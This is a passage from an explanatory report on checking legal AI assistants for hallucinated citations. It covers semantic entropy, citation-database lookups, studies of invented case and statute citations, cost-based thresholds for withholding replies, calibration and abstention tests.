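The entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30, and ten answers with the same meaning would give zero. A developer might show the majority answer when the entropy is below some limit and withhold it otherwise.

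The method misses errors that a model repeats. If all ten answers are "24 hours", there is one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is −1 × 0 = 0. Ten correct answers would get the same score. In one real case, ten reporters asked New York's chatbot whether landlords must accept housing vouchers, and all got the same false answer. A model that has learned a wrong rule, or reads the same misleading passage each time, will reliably repeat the error.

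Flagging a correct reply as invented is less serious than missing an invented one. If somebody asks for an example of a duty under the GDPR, ten correct answers could name ten different duties and get the highest possible entropy. The software can also group answers wrongly, for instance by treating "72 hours" and "72 working hours" as the same. Producing ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computation as producing one.

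### Checking whether a citation exists

A citation check searches a database for each law or case that a reply mentions. It would catch "Article 104 of the GDPR", which does not exist, but would miss a reply that wrongly cites Article 34 as the source of the 72-hour deadline, because Article 34 is real. The result also depends on how complete the database is.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, shows how large this effect can be. Four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and a program looked up every article they cited in a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions. An article that was missing from the database counted as a hallucination. Ovcharov ran the check on a version from May 2026 and again on one that the same registry produced about ten weeks later:

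| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | About 467,000 | 331 million |
| Apparent hallucination rate | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Order of the models, best first | Haiku, Pixtral, Nova Pro, Nova Lite | Nova Pro, Pixtral, Haiku, Nova Lite |

The models' answers were identical in both runs. Nearly all of the apparent hallucinations were real articles that the earlier database lacked. In one answer from a fifth system, the check had flagged six consecutive articles of the customs code that make up the chapter the user asked about. Ovcharov searched a separate register of legislation for all 54 different citations flagged for that system, and every one existed.

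The larger database flagged only four articles. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a housing code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited, and Ovcharov could not determine whether the fourth had been repealed or had never existed. The models differed too little to rank them with either version. A complete database makes the check useful for catching invented article numbers, but the check cannot show whether a real article supports the claim.

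Routine maintenance overwrote the earlier version of the database, so nobody can repeat the first run exactly. Ovcharov therefore simulated a database of the same size by removing records at random from the later version. The simulated scores differed from the original ones by less than 0.02 on average, which is good evidence that the number of records caused the change.

### Citations in court documents

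American case law is harder to check because a checker has to search millions of decisions, many of them behind paywalls. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) first measured how often models invent cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number.

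The rate was about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which are harder to remember and check. That may explain part of the increase. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the best current models invented almost no citations in the Thai tests, though those tests covered statutes, not cases.

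Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI could find such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and put errors into half of them. They added 300 statements that models had written about real cases. Some checkers worked as agents, searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions:

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% |
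| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 76.1% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude's flags were much more reliable, but it missed over a third of the errors. A court clerk who reads every flag anyway might prefer GPT-5, while software that deletes flagged citations automatically would need precision closer to Claude's. Real briefs contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of the flags would be false in practice.

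Gaps in the database caused false flags here too. The test included 132 correct citations that searches of CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinations. GPT-5 flagged fewer, 25%, partly because it often searched elsewhere. Even GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong page references, since the free databases often lack the official page numbers. The agents also found more than ten human-made citation errors in the original briefs.

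### Choosing a threshold

Each of these checks produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the user sees the reply. The decision depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that withholding a reply costs 1 unit, perhaps the time the clinic's manager needs to call a lawyer, and that showing her a wrong reply costs 20. If p is the chance that the reply is wrong, showing it has an expected cost of 20p. The system should show the reply when

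20p < 1, or p < 1/20 = 5%

At a 3% chance of error, the average loss from showing the reply is 0.6 units, which is less than the 1 unit lost by withholding it. At 10%, the average loss from showing it rises to 2 units. If withholding causes a loss only when the reply was right, showing it is better when 20p < 1 − p, where p is the chance of error. That means p must be below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Nobody knows whether 20 is the right ratio. Demir tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10 and knew of no study that had measured the real one for legal research. The right ratio will differ between a student's essay and a notice to a regulator. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool, not the vendor, should choose it because they bear the risk.

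The threshold also has to apply to whatever the user will act on. If a reply contains four claims, each with an independent 2% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or 7.8%. The whole reply therefore fails a 5% threshold, even though each claim passes it. For a reply with 18 claims to pass, each claim would need an error chance below 0.3%. Eighteen is about the average for one system in Das and colleagues' tests.

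### Why the scores need calibration

The 5% rule works only if the system can turn a score into a chance of error. A score is calibrated if it matches how often replies are correct, so that about 95 of every 100 replies with a score of 0.95 are correct. Amazon's documentation does not present its grounding score as a probability, and a minimum of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of replies with that score are correct.

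A company can find out by having experts check a sample of old replies. The results might look like this:

| Grounding score | Replies checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98–0.99 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 0.95–0.97 | 300 | 27 | 9% |
| 0.90–0.94 | 200 | 40 | 20% |

A developer who mistook the score for a probability would set the minimum at 0.95 and show the replies in the second row, 9% of which are wrong. With these invented figures, the minimum should be 0.98. The sample has to be fairly large, because even 60 replies with no errors would only just establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. The company would also have to repeat the exercise when it changes the model or the law changes.

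Scores must distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones as well as be calibrated. If 90% of an assistant's replies are correct, a program that scores every reply 0.90 is perfectly calibrated but does not separate the correct ones from the rest. With a 5% limit on the chance of error, it would withhold every reply.

### When none of the options is right

Demir's October 2026 study tested whether models abstain when the correct legal authority is missing. It used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case without the court's summary of what that case decided. The models had to choose the right summary from five. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right summary with a similar summary of another case, so the correct choice was a sixth option, "none of these".

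Six of the ten models were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The best known is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Chose a wrong summary when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
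| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices but rejected the right answer about a quarter of the time. Gemini best balanced these two errors, but cost about 19 times as much per question as Jev. Most of the language models were small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might abstain more reliably.

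The decision models' advantage is that a user can move the threshold. In a trial on 1,000 passages, Demir compared calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The error was 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models, and 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence. Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate Jev's probabilities, which reduced its calibration error from 0.50 to 0.03. A law firm could run Qwen3-8B without sending clients' documents to another company.

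Combining two models helped more than choosing between them. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. In these reviews, a person had to check a passage even though the right summary was among the options.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio. The following costs per 100 passages come from multiplying the wrong citations by the ratio and adding the unnecessary reviews:

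| Cost of a wrong citation, in reviews | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider | A person checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 5 | 95 | 60 | 69 |
| 20 | 371 | 201 | 69 |

At a ratio of 1, the second model brings no benefit. At a ratio of 5, using both models costs the least. At 20, using both costs almost three times as much as having a person check everything, even though it halves the errors. This test is unusually hard because almost a third of the questions have no right answer. A stricter threshold would do better than simple agreement. Demir found that at a ratio of 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

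Withholding a reply can also do more harm the longer the user waits. If the clinic's manager asks on the second day and a lawyer takes two days to review the draft, she will miss the deadline she was asking about. So the assistant should immediately show her the well-supported claim about the 72-hour deadline and hold back only the claims about the fine and the patients.
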